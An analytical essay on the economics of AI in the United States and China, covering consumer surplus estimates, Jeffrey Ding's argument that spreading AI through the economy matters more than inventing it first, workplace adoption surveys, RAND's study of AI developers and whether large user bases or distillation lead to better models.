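An article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimated the consumer surplus from AI at $97 billion for 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put it at $183 billion by July 2026, about 0.6% of American GDP. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth since then came from additional users.

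An average is the right basis for the total, but this average depends heavily on a few people. In the March survey, 12% of those offered $500 refused it. Counted at $500 each, that 12% accounts for $60 of the $124.50 average. If the seven offers were equally common, about 270 people were offered $500, so only about 33 refused. Using the median instead of the average would give a total of $16 billion.

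The offers were also hypothetical, and people usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Almost half of the respondents used AI for work, so some of the "consumer" surplus is a benefit in their jobs, which GDP may already include. Other choices make the estimate too low, such as leaving out users over 64 and counting someone who would refuse $5,000 as valuing AI at $500.

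Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that users get most of the benefit, because they put worldwide consumer revenue at only $14.2 billion in 2025. That seems right unless the average is far off.

It is unclear whether anyone has made a comparable estimate for China, and the American one is hard to apply there. If China's 700 million users valued AI as much as the average American user does, their surplus would be about $1 trillion a year. If valuations fell in proportion to GDP per head, it would be about $160 billion, slightly less than the American figure. Within the United States, income was only weakly related to how much people valued AI, but the income gap between the two countries is much larger. A lower figure for China would not mean that AI helps people there less, because someone with less money will accept a smaller sum to give up the same benefit.

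### Ding's case for spread over invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies how technology changes the balance of power between countries. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, can change nearly every industry. Ding argues that a country gains more by spreading such a technology through its whole economy than by inventing it first, because widespread use is what raises productivity for decades.

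In a South China Morning Post interview, partly reposted in climateerinvest's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding points out that the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but by 1970 the United States had spread it most widely. Even there, productivity did not rise until four decades after the first electric dynamo, because engineers first had to develop other inventions, such as steam turbines. If AI follows the same path, user numbers in 2026 are a poor guide to which economy will have gained more by 2050.

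The main disagreement is over whether AI will follow that path. Ding contrasts his "diffusion marathon" with the belief, common among American security officials, that the first country to build vastly more capable AI will gain a permanent lead within a few years. If those officials are right, AI's slow, thorough spread through small businesses would come too late to matter.

Ding (2023) was sceptical about China's ability to spread technology. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, he divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into measures of invention, such as research spending by top companies, and measures of spread, such as links between businesses and universities. China's average world rank was 13.8 for invention and 47.2 for spread, compared with 11.9 and 26.9 for the United States. He calls China's weaker performance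 on spread a "diffusion deficit".

These averages depend on which indicators he put in each group, and they predate ChatGPT. Some of his other evidence is also out of date. He described Chinese businesses as slow to adopt industrial robots, but by 2023 China had more robots per factory worker than Germany or the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

Ding names mobile payments as one of the few areas where China deployed technology on a huge scale, while its businesses were slow to take up cloud computing, smart sensors and industrial software. Nearly everyone in China used mobile payments without a similar change in how companies worked, and the same could happen with chatbots.

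Ding attributed much of the difference between countries to education and training. Even when a few brilliant researchers invent a technology, thousands of ordinary companies need engineers who can adapt it. In 2020 and 2021, 159 American universities and 29 Chinese ones employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. This low bar was chosen to show how widely students can get decent AI teaching. Between 2015 and 2019, American academics and companies also co-wrote more than twice as many AI papers as their Chinese counterparts. China has since expanded its AI degrees, but Ding thought it too early to judge the results. He recommended that the United States give more support to community colleges and to centres that help small businesses adopt AI.

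His essay *China's AI Implementation Gap* adds regulatory obstacles to the list of China's problems. But he doesn't assume that the American advantage will last. In the 2026 interview, he said the Trump administration had done more to damage the United States' ability to spread AI than to help it.

Kyle Chan (2026) of Brookings told Congress in April that Chinese officials' goal is to use AI to strengthen many industries and services, through programmes such as AI Plus.

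### From private use to use at work

The common claim that 60% of Chinese employees use AI every week, compared with 37% of Americans, comes from an October 2025 Edelman poll. Edelman asked only people employed by an organisation, so the poll leaves out farmers and many of the self-employed, who make up a large part of China's workforce. Edelman also defined AI to include machine learning, which covers much more than chatbots.

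Across the five countries polled, an average of 63% of managers used AI, compared with 25% of other employees, so a sample with too many managers would inflate the result. But if those averages applied in China, more than nine in ten Chinese respondents would have had to be managers for overall use to reach 60%, so oversampling managers can't explain the whole gap. The American figure is close to a separate estimate, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that 38% of American workers used large language models in December 2025.

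China also leads in other surveys. A Boston Consulting Group report found that 87% of Chinese respondents frequently used AI tools at work, against 72% worldwide, as China Daily (2025) reported in December. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG study, 72% of employees in emerging economies and 49% in advanced ones regularly used AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*. China probably leads among the kind of office employees who answer online surveys. Its lead among all workers is likely smaller and may not exist.

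Private use seems to carry over into work. In the Melbourne study, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, while 42% used tools from their employer. Someone who already has Doubao or ChatGPT on their phone can try it on a work report without waiting for the company to buy anything.

Changing how a company works is much harder than adopting AI. In a 2024 survey by the software firm SAS and Coleman Parkes, 83% of Chinese companies had adopted generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, but only 19% of the Chinese companies had fully implemented it, compared with 24% of the American ones (Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Companies Lead World in AI Adoption Rate*). In another survey, reported by China Daily in July 2025, 46% of Chinese companies used generative AI at scale but only 9% had seen significant results.

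NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that about 70% of companies surveyed in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI, but that it had only small effects on their productivity and employment so far. The survey covered nearly 6,000 executives between November 2025 and January 2026 and did not include China.

US national statistics may be starting to show an effect from AI. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision of the data, and now sees signs of gains from AI. Brynjolfsson agrees, but The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm and that spending on data centres could also explain the growth. Any gain from AI would not necessarily come from private use of chatbots.

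China may also find it harder to turn higher productivity into growth. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, argue that the country is stuck in a cycle of weak demand, excess capacity and falling prices. A factory that can't sell what it already makes gains less from AI that helps it make more. This problem is real, but the paper's title claims too much, since AI can also cut costs or improve products.

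### What AI developers in each country build

In August 2026 the American think tank RAND published *AI Development in the United States and China*, a study of 1,181 companies. RAND collected 26,629 candidates from career profiles, scientific papers, patents and lists of AI firms, then kept only the commercial companies that develop AI themselves, 743 in the United States and 438 in China. It did not question any companies, although some coverage, including Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, calls the study a survey.

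An AI model did most of the work of sorting the companies. Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026) reports that the model had to reject any company for which its reasoning contained words such as "possibly" or "seems". To check the results, people classified 25 randomly chosen companies without seeing the AI's answers, and RAND dropped the variables on which they often disagreed.

About 19% of the companies in each country develop foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. The countries differ more in what the other companies make. In the United States 61% make only software, compared with 26% in China, where many more work on robots and self-driving vehicles. The table gives RAND's percentages by sector and the approximate number of companies they imply.

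| Sector | China | US |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 30% (131) | 15% (111) |
| Transport | 26% (114) | 15% (111) |
| Energy | 12% (53) | 6% (45) |
| Health and life sciences | 17% (74) | 28% (208) |
| Scientific research | 5% (22) | 10% (74) |
| Cybersecurity | 3% (13) | 7% (52) |

The numbers of companies in China and the United States are similar, although the percentages make China look far ahead in industry. RAND probably missed more Chinese companies than American ones, because it relied mainly on English-language sources and because many Chinese developers are inside banks, power companies and other organisations that publish little about their work.

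RAND's data exclude companies that only use AI, so they can't show how many factories or hospitals have adopted it, but they suggest that much of China's industrial AI has little to do with consumer chatbots. According to Huxiu, 57% of the Chinese developers belong to larger, diversified groups, compared with 29% of the American ones, and 16% mainly build AI for internal use. A carmaker, for example, can improve its self-driving software whether or not its workers use Doubao at home.

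### Do more users lead to better models?

Consumer use could still help the whole economy by improving the models that businesses rely on. Lizzi Lee argues that users act as testers. If so, a company can train its model on their requests and corrections, and the better product then attracts more people. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) applies a version of this argument to China and expects data from wide deployment to build up into advantages that are hard to replicate in American models.

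However, the strongest public models are American. Their lead was small in March 2026, when the best American model scored 2.7% higher than the best Chinese one in a ranking cited by Futurism. This lead is consistent with the feedback argument, because American assistants also have more users worldwide. Huxiu cites another RAND study, which put Chinese models' share of global web traffic at 13%.

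Anthropic has some of the best models but far fewer personal users than Doubao, and Meituan built a competitive model without a leading chatbot. So a huge consumer audience is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong model. Computing power, research, and data from programmers and businesses probably matter more.

Companies can also benefit from a rival's users. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities distilled from American models. The committee wants tougher action against Chinese developers, so it has a reason to emphasise this. But to the extent that distillation works, the advantage a company gains from having more users won't last as long.

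Open-weight models weaken the link further, because a developer gets no data from people who run its model on their own computers. The committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, partly because they are cheap. American businesses therefore gain from Chinese models, while the Chinese developers may learn little from that use. Ding cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad, so such a gain would not be unusual.

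The feedback argument is more convincing for agents than for chatbots, because a company can check whether an order arrived but often can't tell whether an answer helped. Alibaba can follow a purchase in Qwen from the request to the delivery and train its model on the steps that failed. That would favour Chinese companies if people in China give agents more everyday tasks than Americans do, but Meta collects similar evidence each time Muse gets stuck on a payment page.
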